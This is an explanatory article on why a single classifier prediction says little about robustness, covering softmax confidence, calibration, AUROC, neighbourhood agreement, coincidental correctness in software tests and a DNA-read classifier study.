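# Why one prediction says little about a classifier's robustness, and what checking neighbouring inputs can reveal

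## What a single prediction reports

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might sort photographs by the kind of animal they show, or customers' messages by the department that can deal with them. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train them on examples that people have labelled, then try them on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. A network's accuracy is the share of the test set that it classifies correctly.

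Accuracy is an average over many predictions, but a doctor reading one scan, or a program routing one message, needs to know about a single prediction. Usually the only information available is the label and the numbers the network outputs with it.

### From scores to a label

For each class, the last layer of the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

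p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit too. Suppose a network has three classes and computes these logits for a photograph:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| fox | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, so "cat" gets a probability of 20.09 / 23.80 = 0.844 and becomes the label. This highest probability is the softmax confidence. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. Both numbers come from one run of the network on one input.

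Confidence and margin usually rise and fall together, but they are different quantities. If the logit for "fox" rose from 0 to 1, the margin would still be 2.0, but the confidence would drop to 0.787 because "fox" would take a larger share of the total. (With only two classes, each number determines the other.) Confidence also depends on the overall scale of the logits. Halving all three original logits would leave the label as "cat" but lower the confidence to 0.629, while doubling them would raise it to 0.980. A network's ranking of the classes therefore doesn't determine how high its confidence will be, which depends on training and can be set badly.

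### Right, confident, calibrated, robust

If the photograph does show a cat, the prediction is right, but checking this requires knowing the right answer. The prediction is also fairly confident, which anyone can see from the output alone. A single output can't establish calibration or robustness, because calibration depends on the classifier's other predictions and robustness depends on how it handles other inputs.

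A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate this with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure miscalibration, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The networks of the time were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the older network's confidence was about right. Guo and colleagues suggest a plausible cause in the training objective, though they do not claim to have shown it. Once a network gets nearly every training example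 right, it can improve its training score only by pushing the probabilities higher. The most effective repair they found was temperature scaling, which changes the confidence without changing the label. It is the halving in the example above, with the divisor chosen using labelled data held back from training.

Even perfect calibration would describe groups of predictions, not individual ones. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses among options described in text and rounds its probabilities to two decimals. It gave 728 answers in Portuguese with a probability of 1.00, and 724 of them were right. That is very good calibration at the top of the scale, but the reported probability does not distinguish the four wrong answers from the right ones.

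A classifier is robust at an input if it stays right when the input changes slightly in ways that don't affect the right answer, such as a little noise, a small rotation or a typo. High confidence does not guarantee robustness. In the same tests, Brom and Weigang found that a single typo could change a decision even when the classifier had given it a probability of 0.9999. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier wrong, without changing the right answer.

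A classifier's predictions can also be stable without being correct. Suppose 60% of a set of photographs show cats and 40% show dogs, and a classifier predicts "cat" with probability 0.6 for every input. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, and changing a photograph never changes its prediction. But it misclassifies every photograph of a dog, along with every slightly altered version.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

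Error detection means identifying wrong predictions without knowing the right answers. A detector gives each prediction a score, and the user accepts predictions that score above some threshold and passes the rest to a person or a slower model. The detector can fail by rejecting a right prediction or accepting a wrong one, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other.

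Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, showed that an ideal error detector would reject a prediction whenever the true probability of an error on that input was above a threshold. Nobody knows that probability, but the model's own estimate of it is one minus the softmax confidence, so softmax confidence is the natural score to try first. It also follows that if the model's probabilities were the true ones, no other score computed from the input could rank predictions better. Another score, including one that uses nearby inputs, can therefore help only where the model's probabilities are wrong.

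The usual measure of a detector does not depend on where the threshold sits. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For a small test set it takes a minute to compute by hand. Say a classifier makes five predictions, three right (with confidence 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60) and two wrong (0.70 and 0.55). There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a right prediction with a wrong one:

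| | Wrong, 0.70 | Wrong, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.95 | right one higher | right one higher |
| Right, 0.80 | right one higher | right one higher |
| Right, 0.60 | wrong one higher | right one higher |

The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. The classifier that always answers "cat" at 0.6 produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence is therefore useless for finding its errors, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

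Calibration can also change while AUROC stays the same. In the five predictions above, the average confidence is 0.72 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the classifier is somewhat overconfident. Squaring every confidence lowers the average to 0.54, which is below the accuracy. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and squaring preserves that order. Calibration depends on the scores' values, so fixing one measure doesn't necessarily change the other.

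A very confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds many of them to exactly 1. Those predictions are then tied, and their order is lost. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. For one accurate network, the AUROC of softmax confidence was 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.86 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The margin avoids this rounding problem because it is computed from the logits, before the softmax step.

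In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small image network once on CIFAR-10. It got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong, and softmax confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.923. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, had the same AUROC. With an entropy threshold that accepted 84.8% of the images, the error rate among the accepted ones was 2.05%, against 7.08% for the whole test set. By those figures, about 174 errors still got through, and the network had correctly classified about two thirds of the roughly 1,500 rejected images. An AUROC above 0.9 made entropy a useful filter here, but it was still far from identifying exactly which predictions were wrong.

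AUROC can also mislead when two detectors are scored on different errors. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some methods require retraining the classifier, which changes the mistakes it makes. If retraining adds mistakes that are easy to detect, the method's AUROC goes up while the system as a whole gets worse. A check that runs an unchanged classifier on a few extra inputs and keeps its original answer avoids this problem, because the check's score and the softmax confidence rank the same predictions.

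### The softmax baseline

The practice of judging detectors against softmax confidence goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel ran trained networks on test sets, recorded the highest softmax probability for each input, and measured how well that number alone separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100, and 0.82 for a simple network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

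The same experiments gave good reason not to read the confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct. The average confidence of wrong predictions was 86% on the digits, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, and when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. They attributed this partly to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in probability. Correct predictions still tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the score can be used to rank predictions.

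Softmax confidence is still the baseline to beat. Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the methods they took from the literature did better across a realistic range of failures. Shin and Kim (2026) improve on it in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* by combining it with a second signal.

### Two questions to keep apart

An input's neighbours are, roughly, the inputs close to it. They bear on two questions that are easy to confuse.

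A single prediction does not show that a classifier is robust. Robustness at an input depends on how the classifier would perform on neighbouring inputs, and running it once does not test any of them.

Error detection can use the classifier's behaviour on neighbouring inputs to score how likely a particular prediction is to be wrong. To be useful, this score must add to the information already in softmax confidence, which requires no extra computation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that softmax confidence ranked predictions on ordinary images better than a score built from neighbours did.

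Jaeger and colleagues make a similar distinction between preventing failures, which is the aim of robustness, and detecting the failures that remain. Robustness and failure detection can give different answers for the same input. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels many of its neighbours, it is not robust there, yet an alarm triggered by the neighbours would be false because the prediction itself was correct. If it gives the photograph and every neighbour the same wrong label, it is still not robust, but the alarm does not go off.

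## The argument that a right answer can be an accident

If a classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels many of its neighbours, which are photographs that differ from it by a small change such as a slight rotation, the right answer is arguably an accident. The argument for this has four premises.

1. The right label is the same for the test input and all its neighbours.
2. The model gives different labels to different neighbours.
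3. So the model is wrong on some of them, and the share it gets wrong is at least one minus the share that have the commonest label.
4. If the model is right on the test input but wrong on many neighbours, its right answer depends on details that are irrelevant to the label.

People draw two conclusions from this. The first is that one right answer does not show that the model is robust at that input, and the premises support this. The second is that low agreement among the predictions for neighbouring inputs is a sign that the answer is wrong, which also requires evidence about where models make their mistakes.

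The argument assumes that the right label stays the same across neighbouring inputs. This can fail, since enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Anyone who can run the model can check whether its labels vary, without knowing the right ones. If the assumption holds, the minimum share of errors can be calculated from those labels. Only the claim about irrelevant details introduces the idea of an accident, and it is the easiest to dispute.

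### Ten neighbours, split six to four

Suppose someone makes ten slightly rotated copies of a photograph, and the model labels six of them "cat" and four "dog". All ten show the same animal, so at least four of the predictions are wrong.

| If the animal is a | Copies labelled correctly | Copies mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 4 |
| dog | 4 | 6 |
| fox | 0 | 10 |

The model has mislabelled at least four of the ten copies, whatever the animal is. More generally, let m be the share of neighbours that have the most common label. The right label's share can't be larger than m, so the share of errors is at least 1 − m. This minimum rises as the labels scatter. If ten labels split four, three and three, at least six are wrong. If all ten labels are the same, the minimum is zero, but all ten could still be wrong.

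Agreement compares the neighbours' labels with the label of the test input. Say the model labels the original photograph "cat", so that agreement is 0.6. If "cat" is right, the neighbours with the right label are exactly the ones that agree, and neighbour accuracy is also 0.6. If "cat" is wrong, all six agreeing neighbours are wrong too. Only the other four could be right, so neighbour accuracy is at most 0.4. For any agreement a, in other words, neighbour accuracy equals a if the model is right on the test input and is at most 1 − a if it is wrong. (With only two classes, it is exactly 1 − a.)

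The two possibilities differ most when agreement is high. At an agreement of 0.95, neighbour accuracy is either 0.95 or at most 0.05. The model is therefore either right or wrong on almost all of the neighbouring inputs, and agreement alone is not enough to tell which.

### From varying labels to a wrong answer

Conclusion A follows because the model makes at least four errors in ten, so it is not robust at this photograph, even if it labelled the original correctly.

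Conclusion B is harder to reach. For a copy picked at random from the ten, the chance that the model labelled it correctly is 0.6 if the animal is a cat and 0.4 if it is a dog. With this split, the chance of a right answer is therefore at most 0.6. In a neighbourhood where all ten labels match, the chance is either 1 or 0. Low agreement is therefore a warning only if matching labels are usually right.

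If the model is right in 95% of the neighbourhoods where all its labels match, a split neighbourhood is clearly a bad sign. But if it is right in only half of them, because it gives the same wrong label throughout each of the others, a split could even be a slightly good sign. Conclusion B therefore needs the premise that errors cluster in regions where the labels vary, and the empirical evidence for that premise is mixed.

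### Rotated and shifted images

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, measured neighbour accuracy for each image. They trained three kinds of network on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They made each neighbour by rotating the image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way and shifting it by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically, and they normally used 50 neighbours per image. Their neighbour accuracy also counts the original image, so if the network gets the original and four of five neighbours right, the score is 5/6.

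The networks did much worse on the altered copies than on the originals. The ranges below cover the three networks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0–90.6% | 68.5–75.5% |
| SVHN | 94.5–95.3% | 78.1–81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.4–93.6% | 61.1–64.2% |

Some of this drop probably comes from the training. Zhong and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with small random shifts but no added rotations, and used the plain images for the other two datasets. An upright original looks more like the training data than a tilted copy does, so it is not a random member of its neighbourhood. The right answers on the originals were therefore partly due to familiar conditions rather than luck, but they still depended on the angle of the picture, which has no bearing on what the picture shows.

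The averages hide large differences between images. Zhong and colleagues call an image weak if its neighbour accuracy is below a chosen cutoff. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, 42% of test images were weak at a cutoff of 0.75 and 20% at 0.50. One bird image was classified as "bird" at every angle they show, while rotated versions of another were classified as "airplane", "cat" and "dog".

These figures support conclusion A quite strongly. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassified only about 10% of the original images. Even if every misclassified image was weak at the 0.75 cutoff, more than 30% of the test set was weak but correctly classified, which is at least about three quarters of the weak images. At the 0.50 cutoff, where the network misclassified most of each weak image's neighbours, at least nearly half of the weak images still had the right label. Weak images could still be more likely than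 strong ones to be misclassified.

Zhong and colleagues also found that an image's neighbour accuracy was often similar from one network to another. It differed by less than 0.2 between any two networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. They suggest that weakness may be mostly a property of the image. If so, comparing the labels from two different networks would miss many weak images, since both networks would be weak on the same ones. The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, though, because many images have a high neighbour accuracy on every network, and two scores above 0.8 always differ by less than 0.2.

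Weak images tended to lie near the boundaries between classes. Zhong and colleagues checked this using the output of each network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers describing the image. They found a centre for each class, then divided an image's distance to its own class's centre by its distance to the nearest other centre. A ratio of 1 means the image is equally far from both. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.955 for weak images and 0.584 for strong ones at the 0.50 cutoff.

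Weaker images had neighbours with more scattered labels. The Simpson index measures this scatter by adding up the squared share of each label. For the split of six to four it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and it reaches 1 when every label is the same. The index's rank correlation with neighbour accuracy was at least 0.85 for every network and dataset. Some link is bound to exist, because no label's share can exceed the square root of the index. The bird with the unstable label had an index of 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so the network must have mislabelled at least 40% of its neighbours, and it actually mislabelled 51%.

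### Detecting weak images

Zhong and colleagues built two detectors to flag weak images without knowing their correct labels. DeepRobust-W needs access to the inside of the network. It is a small second network that uses the second-to-last layer's output for a single image to predict whether the image is weak. It learns to do this from training images with known neighbour accuracy. DeepRobust-B needs only the network's output labels. It makes 15 neighbours of an image, runs the network on them and flags the image if the Simpson index is too low.

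They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are weak) and recall (the share of weak images that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Detector | Average F1, 0.75 cutoff | Best F1, 0.75 cutoff | Average F1, 0.50 cutoff | Best F1, 0.50 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-W | 76.9% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 79.1% |
| DeepRobust-B | 96.5% | 99.1% | 72.9% | 85.7% |

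For comparison, they flagged images whose softmax confidence was below a set level. The F1 of this method was between 10% and 44% at the 0.75 cutoff. On one CIFAR-10 network it caught 1,218 weak images with 206 false alarms, while DeepRobust-B caught 4,714 with 257. Low confidence usually indicated weakness, but many weak images were labelled correctly with high confidence. The gap between the two methods depends partly on the confidence level they chose, since a higher level would have flagged more images.

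DeepRobust-B's high scores are also less surprising than they seem, because its target is the share of rotated and shifted copies that the network gets right, and it works by looking at how the labels of such copies split. The scores show that 15 copies are usually enough to estimate how the network does on a larger number, but not that the detector can find wrong answers, since the Simpson index is also 1 when every copy gets the same wrong label.

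Zhong and colleagues suggest that users trust the prediction for a strong image more than the prediction for a weak one. This advice follows from their results when it concerns how the network would handle a slightly different picture, but using it to judge whether the present label is right relies on conclusion B, which they did not test.

They also tried DeepRobust-W on three networks that steer a simulated car, and made the neighbours by adding rain and fog to the images. These networks output an angle instead of a class, so they counted a prediction as correct if it was close enough to the right angle. For one of the three networks, 45.8% of the images it handled correctly had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75. DeepRobust-W's average F1 at that cutoff was 58.2%, clearly lower than on the classification tasks.

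### Coincidental correctness in software

Software engineers have long dealt with a similar problem called coincidental correctness, in which a test runs defective code but the output is right anyway. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a short program that should return the median of three numbers. One line stores the second number where it should store the first. On the input 3, 3, 5, the program runs the faulty line and returns 3, which is correct only because the first two numbers are equal. On 2, 1, 3, it runs the same line and returns 1, although the median is 2.

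The faulty line in that example does no harm, but in other cases a defect produces a wrong value inside the program that never affects the output. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (Feyzi and Parsa, 2018) gives an example of a program with three inputs. The third input determines whether the program returns the sum of the first two, their quotient or the larger of them. Because of a bug, the program always stores the second number as the larger. With inputs 7, 6 and 3, it returns 6 instead of 7, so the test fails. With inputs 7, 6 and 1, it stores the same wrong value but returns the sum, 13, so the test passes.

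Such passes are very common. Abou Assi and colleagues added checks to 395 real defects in six Java libraries and ran the libraries' own tests. They counted 930 failures. Another 56,274 tests passed after reaching a defect that caused no wrong internal value, and 35,466 passed even though the defect had caused one. That makes nearly 100 coincidental passes for each failure. Excluding one library, Closure, there were still about 15 for each failure.

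Abou Assi and colleagues attribute the tests that passed despite wrong internal values to information loss. When a step in a program turns many possible values into a few, a right value and a wrong one can lead to the same result. The same reasoning applies to classifiers, which reduce an enormous number of possible images to perhaps ten labels, so a network can respond to the wrong features and still give the right label.

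Testers treat a passing test as suspect if it resembles failing ones. Feyzi and Parsa recorded the path each test took through a program, trained a classifier to separate failing paths from passing ones, and flagged the passing tests whose paths were classified as failing. Averaged over six sets of programs, 87% of the flagged tests were coincidental passes, and the method found 89% of all such passes. If the flagged tests were treated as failures, a programmer working down a ranked list of statements would have examined roughly 12% to 18% fewer of them to locate the bugs.

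The comparison with classifiers supports conclusion A. A right label surrounded by wrong ones is poor evidence that a network is robust, just as a passing test that resembles several failing ones is poor evidence that a program works. The comparison doesn't support conclusion B, because a coincidentally correct test has the correct output by definition, and the doubt is about the program. The comparison is also imperfect because similar tests often fail or pass by running through the same faulty line, whereas a network's errors usually can't be traced to one place. A correctly classified image may just be on the right side of a slightly misplaced boundary.

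### Whether a deterministic classifier can be right by accident

A typical trained network always gives the same photograph the same label, so it may seem wrong to call any of its answers accidental.

A stopped clock can be right by accident even though its answer isn't random. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses this standard example from philosophy to explain what reliable classifiers can lack. A clock that stopped at 8:14 is right for someone who happens to look at 8:14, but it would have misled them a minute later. Its answer is accidental because it would have been wrong in very similar circumstances. Many philosophers therefore accept a safety condition, which says that to know something, a person must believe it in such a way that they could not easily have been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists Timothy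 Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as its foremost defenders.

Vandenburgh applies the condition to a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays and relies partly on how much space there is above the patient's shoulders. That feature happened to be useful in training because the images of healthy and infected patients came from different collections. Such a model might be right most of the time, which is enough for overall reliability. But safety concerns each judgment separately, and when the model is right about a particular patient, its answer may depend on how that patient was standing.

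The classifier argument does not fit the safety condition exactly. As Vandenburgh states it, the condition requires the model's answer to be true only in similar cases where the model gives that *same* answer. If the animal in the example of the ten copies really is a cat, every copy labelled "cat" is labelled correctly, so the answer "cat" meets the condition even though four copies are labelled "dog". The stopped clock has the opposite fault, because its output stays the same when the right answer changes.

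To count the four errors, the condition has to be broadened to cover *any* wrong answer that the same method could easily have given to the question. Some philosophers have broadened it this way for another reason, to deal with mathematical truths, which could not have been false under any circumstances. Under the broader condition, a deterministic classifier's right answer can be called accidental, meaning that it would not have stayed right under small changes that leave the question the same.

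How accidental an answer is then depends on which changes could easily have happened. Vandenburgh points out that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to this, because moving a patient a few centimetres is a trivial change but can alter a great many pixels. He also argues that the mere existence of adversarial examples does not undermine a right answer. Ordinary zoo visitors know a zebra when they see one, even though someone could fool them by painting a mule to look like a zebra. That possibility matters only where such tricks are likely. On this view, errors under slight rotation count for more than errors that only a determined attacker would find, at least where cameras are often tilted.

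A right answer can also be more or less accidental. Almost any classifier makes some mistakes near its boundaries, and one wrong neighbour in a thousand is little reason to call a right answer lucky. The argument gives no reason to prefer Zhong and colleagues' cutoff of 0.75 to any other. One practical response is to let the classifier decline to answer. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) objects that ordinary classifiers must name a class for every input, even in regions where the available information doesn't support one, and proposes classifiers that abstain there.

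### Whether a large test set averages the luck out

Another objection is that lucky right answers and unlucky wrong answers should cancel out over many inputs, so a large enough test set should assess the classifier fairly.

If the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will receive later, its accuracy on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy in use, however the errors are arranged among neighbouring inputs. Someone who only wants to know how often the classifier will be right on similar data doesn't need the argument that a right answer can be an accident.

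But very different classifiers can have the same average. Suppose there are 1,000 neighbourhoods and a test set with one randomly chosen photograph from each. The first classifier labels 60% of the photographs in every neighbourhood correctly. The second labels everything correctly in 600 neighbourhoods and nothing correctly in the other 400. The second gets exactly 600 test photographs right, and the first usually gets within about 15 of that number. Yet the second is robust at 600 of the test photographs and the first is robust at none. A larger test set would make the average more precise but wouldn't reveal this difference.

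Measuring robustness at each test input does distinguish them, but the result can depend on which inputs happen to be in the test set. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, studied this with decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its features with a series of thresholds. They counted a classifier as robust at an input if it labelled the input correctly and an attacker could not change that label by altering one feature by a limited amount. Using groups of seven trees and three public datasets, they made 100 new versions of each test set by replacing every input with a random neighbour, meaning a point within a small distance of the original on every feature.

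At the largest distances, the share of robust inputs typically differed by 4 to 7 percentage points between the best and worst versions of the test set, while accuracy differed by about 1 to 4 points. On the diabetes data, an ordinary group of trees was robust at anywhere from 63.0% to 70.1% of inputs. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that a "lucky" test set can make a classifier look safer than it is. However, accuracy varied less partly because they kept only versions on which it stayed roughly the same. The best and worst of 100 versions are also extremes, although a search for even worse neighbours could widen the gap.

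They propose a stricter measure, resilience. A classifier is resilient at an input if it is robust there and no permitted attack can change its label at any neighbouring input. On the breast cancer data, one tree trained to resist attacks was robust at 94.1% of test inputs but resilient at only 79.3%. So at about 15% of test inputs, the tree withstood attacks on the input itself but not on some almost identical input.

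## What counts as a neighbour

The results so far depend on which inputs the researchers treated as close. Zhong and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees, and Calzavara and colleagues let each feature change by up to a fixed amount. For some inputs, though, researchers don't have to choose the nearest neighbours. A short piece of DNA, for example, is a string of letters, and its nearest neighbours are the strings that differ from it in exactly one letter.

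### DNA reads with 404 neighbours each

Sequencing machines produce many short fragments of DNA, called reads, and software works out which organism each one came from. In *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,869 reads of 101 letters from the genomes of an adenovirus, SARS-CoV-2 (which causes Covid-19) and the earlier SARS virus. Because they simulated the reads, they knew which virus each one came from. Every position holds A, C, G, T or N, where N stands for a letter the machine could not identify. Each of the 101 positions can change in four ways, so a read has 404 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. Machine errors and natural mutations both produce such changes without altering which virus the read came from, so the changes are label-preserving.

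The classifier uses how often each letter follows each pair of letters in a genome. For example, T follows TA about 37% of the time in SARS-CoV-2 but 22% in the adenovirus. To score a read against a genome, the classifier multiplies the chance of the first two letters by the chance of each later letter given the two before it. It treats the three viruses as equally likely beforehand, so dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the posterior probability that the read came from that virus. The classifier labels the read with the virus that has the highest posterior probability. This label was right for 4,788 reads, or 81.6%.

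A boundary input is a read with at least one neighbour that the classifier labels differently. Karr and colleagues ran the classifier on every neighbour of every read and found 1,791 boundary inputs.

| | Boundary input | Not a boundary input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 699 (64.7%) | 382 (35.3%) | 1,081 |
| Right decision | 1,092 (22.8%) | 3,696 (77.2%) | 4,788 |
| Total | 1,791 | 4,078 | 5,869 |

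Wrong decisions were almost three times as likely as right ones to be on boundary inputs. Errors therefore clustered where the labels varied, as they must for conclusion B, that low agreement is a sign of a wrong answer, to hold.

The same counts can be used to measure how well the check would detect errors. If a laboratory flagged every boundary input, 39% of the flagged reads would be wrong, as would 9.4% of the unflagged reads. The unflagged error rate is about half the overall rate of 18.4%, but the laboratory would have to recheck three reads in ten. The flag's AUROC, calculated from the table, is about 0.71. A stricter rule would flag only the 190 reads whose neighbours include both of the other viruses. Just over half of those reads would be wrong, but the rule would miss 91% of all errors.

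Any classifier that uses more than one label has boundary inputs, so they are not a defect in themselves. If you turn one read into another with a different label, one letter at a time, the label switches at some step. The reads just before and after that step are neighbours with different labels.

The proportion of boundary inputs varies widely between classifiers. Karr and colleagues compared four classifiers on the same reads. A decision tree was right about as often as the original classifier, but 76% of the reads were boundary inputs for it. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, got every read right because it had trained on them, yet 37% were boundary inputs, so flagging them would have produced only false alarms.

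### Neighbor Similarity

A yes-or-no flag treats a read with one differently labelled neighbour the same as a read with hundreds. Karr and colleagues also propose a graded score, Neighbor Similarity, which compares two distributions over the three labels. The first, p, puts all its weight on the read's own label. The second, q, gives each label its share of the neighbours. The score is one minus the Hellinger distance between them, which is

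H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p_k − √q_k)² ).

Multiplying out the square turns this into √(1 − Σ √(p_k q_k)). Since p is 1 for the read's own label and 0 for the others, only one term of the sum is left, and it is the square root of the agreement a. So

Neighbor Similarity = 1 − √(1 − √a).

This score rises whenever agreement rises, so the two scores rank the reads in the same order and have the same AUROC, though the spacing between their values differs.

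| Neighbours with the read's own label | Agreement | Neighbor Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 404 of 404 | 1 | 1 |
| 403 of 404 | 0.998 | 0.965 |
| 202 of 404 | 0.5 | 0.459 |
| 11 of 404 (the lowest in the data) | 0.027 | 0.086 |

This classifier also reports a point-wise confidence, the highest posterior probability. Karr and colleagues compared the two scores with ROC curves. For every threshold, an ROC curve plots the share of right decisions that a user would accept against the share of wrong ones, and AUROC is the area under it. The two curves were essentially identical, so agreement could stand in for probabilities in classifiers that don't report them. For this classifier, however, measuring agreement took 404 extra runs per read and ranked decisions no better than the posterior probability it had already computed.

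Agreement also cannot rank the 4,078 reads that are not boundary inputs, because all of them, including 382 errors, tie at the top score. A user who wanted to accept only the safest half of the reads could not use agreement to choose among them, whereas posterior probability still varies within this group.

Far fewer than 404 runs can be enough to estimate the score. Karr and colleagues put each read's neighbours in random order and tested how well scores from the first few predicted the full score. With 20 neighbours, the typical error was about 5% of the average score, and using more than 80 brought little improvement. They do not know how far this holds for other problems. A small sample is much worse at finding boundary inputs than at estimating the score. If only one of a read's 404 neighbours has a different label, a random sample of 20 will include it about 5% of the time.

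### Agreement far from the training data

Karr and colleagues also ran the classifier on strings that came from none of the three viruses, so that every answer was wrong.

| Source of the strings | Not boundary inputs | Labelled adenovirus |
|---|---|---|
| The original reads | 69.5% | 32.9% |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| Random letters | 79.2% | 91.2% |
| Human chromosome 1 | 55.4% | 45.6% |

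Agreement was perfect more often for the bacterium and for random letters than for the reads the classifier was built to handle. The classifier gives nearly everything far from familiar data the same label, so a string's neighbours get that label too. The label was probably "adenovirus" because that genome uses three-letter combinations most evenly, which makes a random string more probable under it than under the other two. The human DNA did not follow this pattern, and Karr and colleagues have no explanation.

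Poor training data can have a similar effect. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, changed each letter of the training reads with a set probability, retrained four classifiers and tested them on undamaged reads. Accuracy fell steadily as the probability rose to about 0.75, then collapsed. At 0.75, if the three replacement letters are equally likely, each letter in the training data is random. Above that, all four classifiers labelled almost everything "adenovirus" and boundary inputs began to disappear.

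In another experiment, Karr and Ruane added reads from unrelated organisms, mostly bacteria, to the training data of three of the classifiers. Boundary inputs almost disappeared, even though the added reads shifted many predictions away from the right viruses. Anyone using Neighbor Similarity as a confidence score would have had what Karr and Ruane call "a false sense of security".

### Choosing neighbours for images

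The image counterpart of the one-letter rule is of little use. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million colour values. Moving one value up or down by one step gives roughly 6.3 million nearest neighbours, far too many to check. Karr and colleagues point out that some neighbouring images must get different labels, by the same step-by-step argument as for DNA. But a one-step change in one pixel is invisible and unlike the changes that a camera or a new setting would cause. People therefore have to decide which larger changes to include.

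One option is to count every image that can be made by adding noise to the original within a fixed radius. The radius can limit the change in each colour value or the total change. This gives a precise set that mathematicians can prove things about, but it leaves out the images produced by even a slight turn of the camera.

Neighbours can also come from natural changes to the input, such as rotation, brightness or fog. Zhong and colleagues chose rotations and shifts partly because these happen without an attacker, and partly because a researcher can vary the angle or distance systematically. They gave every altered copy the label of its original, which they describe as the standard assumption in the field.

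### The radius and the right label

The assumption that neighbours share the original input's class becomes less safe as the radius grows, because some neighbours will belong to another class. But if the radius is very small, nearly every input gets the same prediction as all its neighbours, so the check cannot distinguish robust predictions from fragile ones.

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the right label is "negative" below zero and "positive" above it. With a radius of 0.1, the neighbours of the input 0.05 run from −0.05 to 0.15, and a quarter of them are negative. Even a perfect classifier has an agreement of only 0.75 there, so the rule that the share of errors is at least one minus the share of the most common label fails. A classifier that labels all these neighbours "positive" has an agreement of 1 but is wrong about a quarter of them. The share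 of all inputs with neighbours on the other side of zero is 10% at a radius of 0.1 and 30% at a radius of 0.3.

Real classes can also overlap, so even the input itself has no certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. When classes overlap in this way, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, is above zero.

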